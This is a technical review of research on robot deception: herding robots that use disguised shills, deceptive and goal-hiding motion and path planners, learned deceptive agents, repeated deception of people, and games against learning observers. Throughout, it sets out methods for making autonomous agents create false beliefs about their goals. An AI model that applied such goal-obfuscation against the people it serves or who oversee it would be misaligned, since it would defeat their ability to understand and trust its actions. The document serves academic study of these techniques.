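In 2018 Arkin began a project on team misdirection, in which one team of robots tries to lure another to a place where it will be at a disadvantage. *EAGER*, Arkin's summary of the project, divides the methods into pushing, which resembles herding by fear, and pulling, which resembles using a Judas goat, an animal that leads others to slaughter.

Pettinati and Arkin first tried the two methods together in a simulation. The marks began in a circle 10 metres in radius, and the deceiving team had to bring them to another circle 200 metres away within 2,000 time steps. A pushing robot approached the marks from behind and repelled them. The team also had shills, accomplices that mingled with the marks and then headed for the goal while giving a signal to follow, which might, for example, falsely indicate safety.

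The marks ignored this until they saw enough robots urging them on or already moving. The threshold was one robot for half of the marks and two for the other half. After reaching its threshold, a mark moved towards the nearest shill and away from the pusher. Pettinati and Arkin ran 20 trials of each combination of team, number of marks and obstacle. The table shows the average percentage of marks that reached the goal.

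| Deceiving team | 4 marks, no obstacle | 4 marks, large obstacle | 12 marks, no obstacle | 12 marks, large obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pusher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One shill | 21% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| One pusher and one shill | 100% | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| One pusher and two shills | 93% | 58% | 58% | 44% |

Working alone, the pusher failed because the marks scattered. It steered towards a point behind the centre of the group, and when the group split up it got stuck in the middle. Real sheepdogs, and robots that have herded ducks, benefit because the animals bunch together when frightened, which these marks did not do. The shills gave the marks a common direction but often left them behind, and the pusher kept them moving.

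With four marks and either no obstacle or a small one, two shills took longer than one to bring all the marks to the goal because they pulled the group apart. With 12 marks, no combination ever delivered all of them. Pettinati and Arkin also ran three demonstrations with small physical robots and three marks. Without a shill, the group split and the pusher brought only one mark to the goal. With one or two shills, all three marks travelled smoothly to the goal.

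It is debatable how much of this is deception. A mark that flees from a threatening robot may be judging the situation correctly. The shills' call is a better candidate if it promises something false, but the marks could tell the shills apart from themselves and followed them because they were programmed to. Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan's later study, *Wolves in Sheep’s Clothing*, describes fear-based herding as fundamentally different from its own deceptive approach.

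### Shills that look like everybody else

For that later study, Pettinati and colleagues removed the pusher and made the shills indistinguishable from the marks. They explain the design by describing a crowd outside a stadium. A woman hurries away, and a man nearby notices but does nothing. When a second person, who might be her accomplice, hurries after her, the man wonders whether there is an emergency and follows, and others follow him.

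The simulated marks use a similar rule. Each mark compares the current positions of robots within a certain distance with their positions ten steps earlier, and treats any robot above a certain speed as moving "with intent". When it detects enough such robots, it moves towards them. Only the leader has the goal's location, and it sets off quickly in that direction. The shills wander among the marks until the leader signals to them, then follow the leader and the other fast-moving robots.

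Shills made no significant difference with 12 marks that had thresholds of only one or two robots. On open ground, the leader brought all the marks to the goal in the median run, whether alone or with one or two shills.

Pettinati and colleagues then made the marks harder to persuade by giving them thresholds from one to seven. At first the deceiving team mostly failed, and the median was below 25% with or without shills. The shills caused the problem by responding so strongly to the moving crowd that its pull cancelled the leader's, and the whole group often stopped just short of the goal. The researchers reduced the shills' attraction to the crowd and ran ten more trials of each combination.

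| Median share of cautious marks that reached the goal | No shills | One shill | Two shills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Large obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences on open ground were highly significant (p < 0.001) and are the project's clearest evidence that disguised accomplices can help. However, the researchers adjusted the shills after seeing them fail, so the result shows only what well-tuned shills can do in this setting.

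The leader probably needed help because each mark counts only robots that are nearby and in view. If every mark could see every other robot, the leader alone should have been enough. It would set off the one mark with a threshold of one, those two robots would set off the two marks with a threshold of two, those four would set off the marks with thresholds of three and four, and the rest would follow. Instead, the chain presumably broke when the fast-moving robots spread out. The shills helped by keeping more of them close to the undecided marks.

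The large obstacle blocked the shills' view of the leader, and the group stalled behind it. Pettinati and colleagues conclude that the shills made no difference in this condition, but the spread of the results suggests otherwise. Without shills, no marks reached the goal in any run. With either one or two shills, the proportion of marks that reached it had a standard deviation of 0.478, close to the largest possible. The shills must therefore have moved most of the marks in some runs, probably three or four out of ten, though ten runs are too few to establish an effect of that size.

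Pettinati and colleagues suggest that shills could keep the leader in view or know the location of the goal themselves. The shills could also model the marks' movements and coordinate their own. But the researchers point out that each extra behaviour makes the shills less like the marks and gives the marks another way to detect them.

The marks in these experiments follow anything that moves quickly, a tendency that seems easy to exploit but comes from a useful ability. Arkin's laboratory had earlier used a similar attraction between robots to help them form groups for a task. Raising every robot's threshold would make a team harder to mislead, but also slower to follow a member that had a good reason to hurry. The laboratory has since tested another defence, in which some robots detect the misdirection and push their team-mates back. Enough of these robots can stop the deceiving team.

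## Movements and routes that hide the robot's goal

People can often guess where a robot is going from the first part of its movement. A robot that can predict this guess can choose a movement that misleads people about its goal, or one that reveals nothing about it. To predict the guess, the robot needs an observer model, which is an assumption about how people infer the goal from what they see. Planners that choose these movements are used after someone has decided to hide a goal, and they search for the movement that hides it best. Wagner and Arkin's test, by contrast, determines whether deception is warranted.

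### Guessing the goal from half a movement

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied a robot that reaches for one of two bottles while somebody watches. They expanded the work in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), which contains seven user studies. Their observer model came from earlier research on legible motion, which is motion that makes the robot's goal obvious as early as possible. The observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and so favours whichever goal makes the movement so far look least wasteful:

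P(G | movement from S to Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

S is the starting position and Q is the current one. C is the cost of the movement so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost from S to G. P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

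C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. If the goals were equally likely at the start, their odds depend only on how much the cost of reaching each one has fallen since then. Suppose the two bottles also started equally far away, and the hand's movement has reduced the cost of reaching the left bottle by 3 units and the right bottle by 1. The odds on the left bottle are then exp(3 − 1), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

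Because C cancels out, this observer's guess doesn't depend on the route the hand took to Q. The guess is the same whether the hand went straight there or made a long detour, though a person would probably treat the two routes differently.

### Three ways to mislead the observer

A legible robot keeps the probability of its true goal high throughout the movement. Dragan and colleagues reversed this in three ways:

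- Exaggerated motion picks a decoy goal, one that the robot doesn't want, and maximises its probability over the whole movement. The hand swings out towards the decoy, beyond the straight line to the real bottle, and turns back late.
- Switching motion alternates. In their version it conveys the decoy for the first quarter of the movement, the true goal for the second, the decoy again for the third and the true goal for the last.
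- Ambiguous motion minimises the difference between the two goals' probabilities, so the hand travels up the middle and commits itself at the end.

The planner finds such a movement by starting with the efficient one and repeatedly bending it slightly in the direction that most improves the total, while keeping it smooth and clear of obstacles. This took less than a second for a robot arm with seven joints. Because of the smoothing, the planner tends to avoid sudden changes of speed or direction, which can be useful for deception.

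According to the formula, exaggerated motion should work best because it makes the observer confident but wrong about the goal, while ambiguous motion leaves the observer unsure and possibly still able to guess correctly.

### What people saw in the movement

Dragan and colleagues began by asking six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. The novices exaggerated towards another goal in 67% of cases, switched in 14% and stayed ambiguous in about 5%. In another 7%, they moved normally to the wrong goal and then went to the right one. When asked for a typical movement before the deceptive ones, all of them drew a straight line, which supports the assumption that people expect efficient movement.

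The next study tested whether such paths deceive people. Each of 234 participants, recruited online, watched one video of the disc, cut off partway along its path, then said which of two goals the disc was heading for and rated their confidence. The planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path and a novice's path all produced significantly more wrong answers than a straight line (p < 0.0001). The novice's path, in which the disc hovered around the decoy before leaving, deceived people longest. By the last of the three stopping points, 65% of those who watched the planner's smoother path identified the true goal. The formula cannot produce hovering, which Dragan and colleagues list among the creative strategies they would still like to model.

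Another 313 people compared the three strategies at six stopping points. Exaggerated motion deceived them most, then ambiguous motion, then switching, and every difference was significant (p < 0.0001). Switching's rank depends partly on where the videos stopped. Ambiguous motion deceived more people than the formula predicted, because a surprising number were very sure that the disc was going to one side when it was moving straight up the middle.

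The results also held in videos of the real arm, which 120 people watched. Some explained their wrong answers with reasoning that matched the observer model, saying that the initial swing would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. Others guessed correctly for bad reasons, such as a mistaken theory of how the arm worked.

Only 12 people faced the robot in person, in a game where they had to work out which bottle it was reaching for and grab that bottle first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot used exaggerated motion. Seven of the 12 thought it had deceived them on purpose, two attributed the deception to a programmer, and three made excuses for the robot, such as that it had to stretch its arm out. Their ratings of the robot as an adversary rose and their trust in it fell, and both changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's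 discussion also reports significant increases in engagement and perceived intelligence, but the increase in engagement was not significant after the correction, and the increase in perceived intelligence was not significant even before it (p = 0.11).

These studies are good evidence that a single exaggerated movement misleads people who have no reason to be suspicious. In the first round of the final study, on repeated deception, the exaggerated movement fooled every viewer, compared with about 40% for ambiguous motion, but its advantage did not last. The task made deception easier because there were only two goals, close together, and the viewers only had to watch. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes a more lifelike setting, in which people walked up and down a hallway to place stickers on easels while a robot came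 towards them. As its title indicates, the effect of motion designed to be clear depended partly on whether the person was distracted. Deceptive motion presumably needs the observer's attention just as much.

### Routes on a map and the last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, moved the problem from a tabletop to a map. Their example is a convoy carrying an important person to one of five possible destinations, while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one. The observer ranks destinations by cost difference:

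cost difference = cheapest cost from the current position to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

A lower number means the goal is more likely. The number is the quantity in Dragan and colleagues' formula with the sign reversed, so both observer models infer the goal in the same way.

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is then more likely than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, including when there is a tie. Every route ends at its real goal, so it has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. The planner tries to put this point as close to the real goal as it can. The distance still to go matters, rather than the time spent deceiving, because a convoy could circle a decoy all day and still have a long final drive that reveals its goal.

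In an invented example, a robot starts at column 4, row 0 of a small grid. Its real goal is at column 8, row 8, and a decoy is at column 0, row 8. A step up or sideways has length 1, and a diagonal step has length 1.4. The shortest path to either goal takes four diagonal steps and four straight steps, for a total length of 9.6. The goals are 8 apart.

Masters and Sardina give a formula for the distance from the real goal within which no step can be deceptive:

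r = (c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the cost from the start to the real goal, b is the cost from the start to the decoy, and c is the cost between the two goals. In the example, r = (8 + 9.6 − 9.6) / 2 = 4, so the best possible last deceptive point is at column 4, row 8, a cost of 4 from the real goal on the way to the decoy. Reaching either goal from there costs 4, so both have a cost difference of −5.6 and the observer can't tell which one the robot is heading for. With several decoys, the planner uses the smallest r.

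| Route | Total cost | Last deceptive point | Cost still to go from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonally right, then up | 9.6 | The start | 9.6 |
| Up 4, then diagonally right | 9.6 | Column 4, row 4 | 5.6 |
| Up 8, then right | 12 | Column 4, row 8 | 4 |
| To the decoy, then right | 17.6 | Column 4, row 8 | 4 |

Two routes have the same length, 9.6, but one reveals the goal at its first step and the other hides it for four steps, so some deception adds no distance. If the grid did not allow diagonal steps, the most deceptive route, up 8 and then right, would also be no longer than any other. Masters and Sardina make the general point that a route can be deceptive without being longer than necessary if it is also an efficient route to somewhere else.

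They tested four strategies on 50 problems set on video game maps, each with three extra, randomly placed destinations. They checked each route at several points before it came within distance r of its goal.

| Strategy | Average cost | Extra cost | Routes deceptive halfway to r | Routes deceptive just before r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route, no deception | 215.9 | – | 40% | 12% |
| Visit the decoy first | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
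| Head for the best last deceptive point | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but lean towards the decoy | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but avoid every truthful step | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding every truthful step looks best on deception and path cost, since it was fully deceptive and added only a fifth as much cost as visiting the decoy, but it took nearly 7,000 times as long to compute as the lowest-cost route. It was slow because the program calculated the probabilities during planning. Masters and Sardina say that calculating them once for the whole map would eliminate the difference in computing time.

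The 100% figures don't show that a person would be fooled. The strategy rejects any step that the observer model would classify as truthful, and the experiment scored the result with the same kind of model, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The test does show how much efficiency a robot loses by deceiving fully on realistic maps, which nobody could have worked out from the formula alone.

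Counting a tie as deception also makes the shorter route look better than it is. On the route that goes up and then right, the observer considers two goals equally likely and will pick the real one half the time. On the route through the decoy, the observer is nearly certain of the wrong goal for much of the journey. In the convoy example, an assassin would have to guess between two towns on the first route, but would go to the wrong town on the second. However, Masters and Sardina note that a human observer would rule out the decoy as soon as the convoy drove through it without stopping, while their memoryless observer would stay fooled until the last deceptive point.

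The last deceptive point is late enough if the observer can't react before the robot reaches its goal. If the convoy's final stretch takes twenty minutes, the deception succeeds against an assassin who needs an hour to get into position but fails against one who needs five minutes, however deceptive the rest of the route was.

### Learned values in place of a map

Masters and Sardina's planner needs a map with known costs. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that would also work without one, so they used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. The agent learns a value function, usually written Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation and acting well afterwards.

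The agent learns one Q-function for its real goal and one for each decoy. To estimate how an observer will interpret an action, it compares the action's value with that of the best available action, once for each goal. If an action is best for the decoy but 2 points worse than the best action for the real goal, it counts 2 points against the real goal. The agent adds up these shortfalls over all its actions so far and turns the totals into probabilities with the same exponential rule that Dragan and colleagues used. On a map with fixed costs and no discounting of later rewards, the totals rank the goals exactly as Masters and Sardina's cost differences do. The agent is therefore modeling the same observer as before, but it can do so without a map.

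Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive agent. The ambiguity agent considers only actions that bring it nearer its real goal, and picks the one that leaves the probabilities of the possible goals most even. It ignores a decoy goal once that goal no longer makes sense, because otherwise it zigzags to keep every goal plausible. The irrationality agent gives some weight to its real goal and some to actions that make no sense for any goal.

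The agents were tested on 40 path-planning layouts and ten Pacman maps. The score was how far the likeliest wrong goal was ahead of the real one on average, so a negative score means that the real goal was ahead.

| Agent | Average lead of the likeliest wrong goal | Compared with the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | – |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | p = 0.04 |
| Irrationality, lower weight | −0.13 | p = 0.009 |
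| Irrationality, higher weight | −0.009 | p < 0.001 |

All the scores are negative, so even the most deceptive agent only brought the wrong goal about level with the real one. The evidence for the ambiguity agent is weak, because p = 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. Some of the most deceptive agent's routes were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The paper gives its higher weight as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. The ambiguity agent took much shorter routes. Liu and colleagues suggest that an honest agent might be preferable where hiding the goal matters only a little.

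Sixty-nine people also watched the path-planning agents, knowing that an agent might be trying to hide its destination. This warning made the study a harder test of deception than the studies of robot arms. Each person saw 38 partial routes, which stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey, and estimated how likely each possible destination was.

After a quarter of the route, people guessed the destination little better than chance. The deceptive agents generally misled them, more so with five possible destinations than with three. The effect lasted to the 75% point, though the algorithmic observer had identified the destination by then. But with three destinations, people guessed the ambiguity agent's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's at 75%. The difference was less than three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise.

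Early in the honest agent's route, people tended to favour a wrong destination, presumably because the warning had made them suspect a bluff. The warning did not help them recognise misleading movements either. The study had no unwarned group for comparison on the same routes.

Using learned values lets the method apply to problems like Pacman, where the agent collects rewards along the way and there is no single destination to measure distances from. The path-planning half of the experiment is less of an advance, because its agents learned their values by value iteration, which needs a model of the environment. Only the Pacman agents learned from experience alone. Liu and colleagues also describe their agents as having no explicit observer model, but this is hard to accept for the ambiguity agent, which chooses every action by calculating what an observer would believe.

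### Friendly and hostile observers

All these planners assume a single observer who sees everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that this is unrealistic even for legible motion, because how a movement looks depends on where the person is watching from. A deceptive robot can exploit this. It can also have more than one observer, and may aim to inform one while misleading another.

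*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (February 2026) combines these complications. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a motive between −1 (fully hostile) and 1 (fully friendly). The planner scores a route by the probability each observer assigns to the true goal while the robot is in view, with early moments counting for more. It favours routes that score high with friendly observers and low with hostile ones, weighting each observer's score by motive. The user chooses whether the robot feints towards a decoy in front of hostile observers or stays out of their sight.

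Even with one friendly observer, the observer's limited view changes the best route. A conventional legible path curves away from the other goals, and here that took the robot out of the observer's view. It scored 0.333, worse than a straight line (0.440) or the new planner's path (0.452). The next table gives the scores when a friendly and a hostile observer watched at the same time.

| What the observers can see | Route | Score with friendly observer | Score with hostile observer |
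|---|---|---|---|
| Regions overlap in part | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Feint | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly region (motive 1) inside hostile region (−0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Feint | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile region (−1) inside friendly region (0.25) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Feint | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the observers' regions partly overlap, the method works as intended. The robot shows the friendly observer where it is going, then avoids the hostile observer's region or crosses it too briefly to reveal much. Staying out of sight worked better than feinting. The feint was not really convincing here either, because the hostile observer assigned the decoy a lower probability than he would have if the robot had moved in a straight line.

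When one region lies entirely inside the other, the feint lowers the friendly observer's score about as much as the hostile observer's. This happens because two observers who see nearly the same movement and reason in the same way will reach nearly the same conclusion. A path can inform a friend and mislead an enemy only if the friend sees or knows something that the enemy doesn't. If the robot can send its friends a private message, it doesn't need to signal to them by its movement and can concentrate on misleading the enemy.

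The experiments were simulations without obstacles, and the planner knew in advance what each observer could see and which side they were on. On a real base, getting this information could be harder than planning the route.

### Planning under changing conditions

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, plan deceptive routes when actions have uncertain results, such as a delivery that may run into traffic. They express the search for a route as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a computer can find the best solution overall, not just one that is better than similar solutions. The user can choose exaggeration or ambiguity and limit the chance of arriving late. They tested their method on the streets of Manhattan with real travel times, and compared it in user studies with the methods of Dragan and colleagues and of Masters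 and Sardina.

A planner like this works out the whole route at once and has to start again if a road closes. The method in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) plans only a few steps at a time. At each step, the robot scores the short moves it could make, giving higher scores to those that bring it closer to the true goal or the decoy. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The user can change how much the decoy counts during the journey, so the robot can head for the decoy and then turn sharply, or drift away from it gradually.

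In one test, Fang and colleagues set the randomness low, and the robot closely followed the route that Savas and colleagues' method had found by planning the whole journey. In another, the robot had to get round an obstacle, and in all 500 runs it headed, on average, more toward the decoy than toward the true goal. The method also works for teams, but if every robot's move affects every other's, the number of combinations grows very quickly. One robot with four possible moves and a three-step plan has 64 options, while three such robots have 262,144. Fang and colleagues suggest examining only the most promising combinations.

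The 2026 planners are clearly more flexible than those of 2014 and 2017, but it is hard to say how much better they are at deceiving. The papers measure different things, from the share of deceptive steps to the angle of travel, so the planners can't be ranked on a common scale. The angle measures the robot's direction and doesn't show what anyone believed. The two 2026 planners described above were tested only in simulation, so the numbers from Dragan and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues remain more informative about people.

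In *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026), a robot has to reach a goal by a deadline without straying too far from its intended course or revealing its intention. The adversary is only a term in the robot's calculations that represents the risk of discovery, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves open how a robot in the field would find out what a real adversary believed. Some recent studies with people involve no planning by the robot. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), researchers scripted playful tricks in which a robot pretends to hand something over, and each person experienced only one deceptive handover.

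### An observer who expects efficiency

Nearly all these methods depend on an observer who expects the robot to take an efficient route and does not suspect a trick. Masters and Sardina state this assumption and consider it reasonable for a first or only encounter. The studies of robot arms support their view, since people who noticed the odd movement often found an innocent explanation for it.

Savas and colleagues' model has a parameter for how efficiently the observer expects the robot to move. As this expectation falls, the observer can infer less from a detour, until every goal looks equally likely whatever the robot does. Misleading him is then impossible, and the robot's best plan is to take the shortest route. So a robot can deceive with its route only if observers think it normally goes straight to its goal. A delivery drone might have that reputation, but a robot vacuum cleaner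 probably doesn't.

Suspicion undermines exaggerated motion more than ambiguous motion. As with the false trail in hide-and-seek, an observer who knows the rule behind an exaggerated motion can rule out the decoy, and if there are only two goals, that leaves the true one. One of Dragan and colleagues' participants moved his own arm normally towards the wrong object because he thought exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious. Ambiguous motion can still work against a suspicious observer, since knowing that the robot is hiding its goal doesn't reveal what the goal is. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) assume that the observer knows exactly how the robot chooses its actions. The robot can't count on giving such an observer a false belief, so they try to leave him as uncertain as possible about its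 secret.

The extra length of a deceptive route matters for the same reason. It uses fuel and time, and it can also give the deception away. A convoy that drives 74% further than necessary gives an observer reason to wonder why. The 15% detour that Masters and Sardina achieved is easier to explain by a closed road or a bad driver, and deceptive routes on a grid that add no distance need no explanation. Their planner should therefore be most useful when the real goal and a decoy lie in roughly the same direction, because the robot can then hide its choice for much of the way while adding little distance. If the goals lie in opposite directions, the robot has to go well out of its way to mislead anyone, and an observer who remembers its earlier path will see it turn round.

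## Opponents that learn or reason about being deceived

A soldier who suspects that the muddy tracks are fake can search the other hiding place. A robot that expects this should leave tracks to its real hiding place, and a soldier who expects that should follow the tracks after all. Wagner and Arkin's robot stops at the first step of this reasoning, but their general description of a mark allows for a more suspicious one, because the mark picks whichever action looks best given everything he knows, which could include how robots hide. Later researchers have tried to deceive people who remember earlier tricks, a neural network that learns from past routes, and a robot that knows every plan its opponent might have.

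### How far people follow the regress

Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, studied the regress using pictures of apartments. One of two residents takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back, and a detective uses the crumbs to work out who did it. In their model, a naive suspect takes a short path, and a naive detective assumes everybody does. A sophisticated suspect weighs the length of the path against the risk that a naive detective will accuse them. A sophisticated detective allows for such suspects. In these terms, Wagner and Arkin's hider is a sophisticated suspect facing a naive detective.

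In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths to and from a fridge, half to fetch a snack honestly and half to steal one. The thieves' paths back were about two tiles longer on average than the honest ones, but their paths to the fridge, when they had no crumbs to drop, were about the same length. People evidently had little trouble planning for a naive detective.

Another 100 people played detective. Those who knew that the thief was trying to avoid suspicion gave answers about 10 points closer to "uncertain", on a scale that ran 50 points in each direction. Teo and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about deceptive plans. But even a detective who reasoned perfectly would be less certain, because a careful thief's crumbs reveal less. A formula based only on the distances between the suspects, the crumbs and the fridge matched the suspicious detectives' answers better than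 the recursive model did, so many of these detectives may have used a rule of thumb.

An opponent who doubts a robot's false signals does the robot less harm than one who infers the opposite of what they suggest, because a soldier who ignores false tracks and searches at random is no more dangerous than if the robot had left none. Quiet Babylon quotes Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion that spying may be so opaque that it hardly matters what you tell your enemy, as long as he knows you are trying to tell him something.

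### Deceiving the same person twenty times

Ayub and colleagues treated repeated deception as a problem of memory, because people stop being fooled by a movement they have seen before. Their simulated robot drives to one of two targets. It can use the exaggerated, switching and ambiguous movements that Dragan and colleagues designed, or go straight to the target. Ayub and colleagues expected the honest route to become deceptive once people had seen the exaggerated one, because the two start the same way. They also made a second version of each deceptive movement, in which the robot turns back to the other target at the last moment.

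The robot chooses among the four strategies at random, starting with a probability of 0.25 for each. After using one, it halves that strategy's probability and divides the amount removed among the strategies it has used less often. Suppose it exaggerates in the first round and switches in the second:

| | Exaggerated | Switching | Ambiguous | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
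| After exaggerating | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| After switching | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

Once the robot has used all four strategies, the program restores the probabilities from one round earlier so that it doesn't have to store a growing history. The paper's printed formula, p = λ(1 − previous p) with λ = 0.5, would raise the probability of a strategy the robot had just used from 0.25 to 0.375. That contradicts the paper's description, so Ayub and colleagues probably intended to halve the probability.

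They call the method a variation of a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent whose actions lead from one state to another and earn rewards. The label is loose, because the method has no rewards to maximise. The robot chooses what to do at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has already done. The program records the viewer's guesses, but the robot ignores them, so it would treat someone who had seen through its exaggerated movement the same as someone who was fooled every time.

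Ayub and colleagues justify the lottery with entropy, calculated from the share of rounds in which the robot uses each strategy. Entropy reaches its maximum of 2 when all four strategies are equally common. In simulated sequences of 20 rounds, their method averaged 1.98 and purely random choice averaged 1.79. However, this entropy score measures how evenly the robot uses its strategies, not how hard they are to predict. A robot that repeated the four strategies in the same order would score 2, but viewers would soon notice the pattern, as Ayub and colleagues acknowledge. Making repeats less likely also gives an attentive viewer a clue about the next strategy, which purely random choice would not.

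To measure deception, they asked people to move a slider between 0 (the left target) and 1 (the right target) while the robot drove. They calculated two scores:

Error = (1/τ) ∫ |T − μ(t)| dt

Confusion = (1/τ) ∫ t |μ′(t)| dt

T is the true target, μ(t) is the slider's position at time t, μ′(t) is how fast it is moving, and τ is the length of the round. Error is 0 for someone who stays on the true target throughout, 1 for someone who stays on the wrong one, and 0.5 for someone who never moves the slider from the middle. Confusion measures how much people change their minds, with late changes counting for more, but a late correction scores the same as a late mistake.

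Thirty students watched the adaptive robot and thirty watched one that chose its strategies at random. The table shows the adaptive group's published figures, averaged over blocks of five rounds.

| Rounds | Average error | Average confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 6–10 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 11–15 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 16–20 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

People's error was highest in the first round, at 0.57, and this was the only round in which it was significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.007). After that, they were wrong about as often as they were right. Even after 20 rounds they hadn't learned to identify the robot's target, but its movements were no longer pushing them towards the wrong one. The robot was still succeeding by Ayub and colleagues' broad definition of deception, but it was now mostly hiding its target rather than creating false beliefs about it. Because its strategies included last-moment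 reversals, even a perfect memory of earlier rounds would not have reliably revealed the target.

Ayub and colleagues report that the two groups were similar for the first four rounds, and that the adaptive robot then produced significantly more error and confusion in every round, except for confusion in the last one. This comparison is harder to check because they show the random group's scores only as curves, and the table they cite for it tests the adaptive group against fixed reference values.

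The adaptive group also rated the robot from 1 to 7, giving it an average of 6.1 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust. Such low trust would be fine in a computer game but a serious drawback for a robot that sometimes needs people to believe it.

### A planner and an observer that both learn

Ayub and colleagues' robot responds only to its own past choices. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, the deceiver also responds to its opponent. The paper's example is a truck that carries cash through a city while potential robbers study its routes.

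The observer is a neural network that first trains on honest, direct routes. On each trip, it receives the first 40–60% of the route and assigns a probability to each of five possible goals. After the trip, it receives the true goal and the rest of the route and uses them to improve its predictions.

Fixed strategies become less effective against this observer. The ambiguity agent that Liu and colleagues designed does well at first because its routes look unlike anything in the observer's training. But the agent takes much the same route to a goal every time, so once the observer has learned where an odd route ends, it can use the route's oddity to identify the goal.

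If the agent tries to keep up by changing its route after each trip, using the observer's latest prediction, it is always planning for an outdated version of the observer, because the observer also changes after each trip. According to the paper, this lag accumulates until the deception fails.

The paper's own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes two kinds of adjustment. After each trip, the agent sees the probabilities that the observer assigned and changes its policy to earn a higher reward. The reward for deception is:

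deception reward = (1 − P) × reward for reaching the goal

P is the probability the observer assigned to the true goal. Reaching the goal is worth 100, so the deception reward is 80 if the observer thinks all five goals are equally likely (P = 0.2) and 10 if it is 90% sure of the right one. Each straight step reduces the reward by 1, so it would be worth taking up to about 70 extra steps to raise the deception reward from 10 to 80. The agent also gains from making the observer's probabilities more even.

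After every two trips, the agent makes the other adjustment, to the policy from which its next round of learning starts:

new starting policy = old starting policy − β × (gradient of the loss after the two trips)

The loss measures how badly the agent did once it had adapted, and β sets the size of the change. The aim is to find a starting policy that needs only a small adjustment to deceive the next version of the observer. When the researchers made this adjustment after every trip instead, the agent did little better than one without it. Waiting too many trips also made the agent slightly worse, because the adjustments came too late.

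They ran 400 trips on simulated grids and repeated the experiment 100 times. The observer consistently gave the true goal a lower probability against the new method than against any of the others, including an honest agent and the ambiguity agent. The new method's routes were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer considered most likely. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the new one least. The paper plots these differences as curves without giving the figures, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the safety gain.

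The reason the method works is less certain. In the paper's theory, the advantage comes from a gradient term that accounts for how the observer will learn from the agent's route. The gradient given in the method's description lacks that term, and according to an appendix, the program also left out second-order derivatives to reduce computation. The advantage may therefore have a simpler cause, such as the greater variety of the agent's routes.

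The agent also sees the observer's estimate of where it is going, which a real deceiver would rarely know. A security company trying to mislead robbers about a truck's destination might find out only whether they turned up at the right place, which tells it much less. The observer makes one small adjustment after each trip, based only on that trip, whereas a patient enemy could record every route and compare them all.

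### A game with private types

Even an opponent that has never met the deceiver can be hard to deceive if it understands how each kind of deceiver would behave. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a game with such opponents. As in *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, each robot has private information and tries to minimise its expected total cost over a fixed number of stages. The private information, called the robot's type, stays the same throughout. All the robots know which types are possible, but each knows only its own type. At every stage, they observe each other's positions, update their beliefs about each other's types, and move.

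The example is a chase between two drones. The evader has 40 stages to reach either Normandy or Calais, and the pursuer wants to be close to it at the end. The evader is really going to Calais. The pursuer updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in Calais = b × p_C / [b × p_C + (1 − b) × p_N]

Here b is the previous belief that the evader is going to Calais, and p_C and p_N are the probabilities of its latest movement if it is going to Calais or to Normandy, respectively. Random noise affects every movement, so no single movement is conclusive.

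Suppose false intelligence has left the pursuer only 10% confident that the evader is heading for Calais, as in one of Huang and Zhu's simulations. The rest of this example is invented. The two possible harbours are 20 km apart, and each revealing movement is twice as likely if the evader is heading for Calais than if it is heading for the other harbour. If the pursuer ignores fuel and wants to minimise the expected square of its final distance from the evader, it should aim for the average of the two harbours' positions, weighted by its beliefs.

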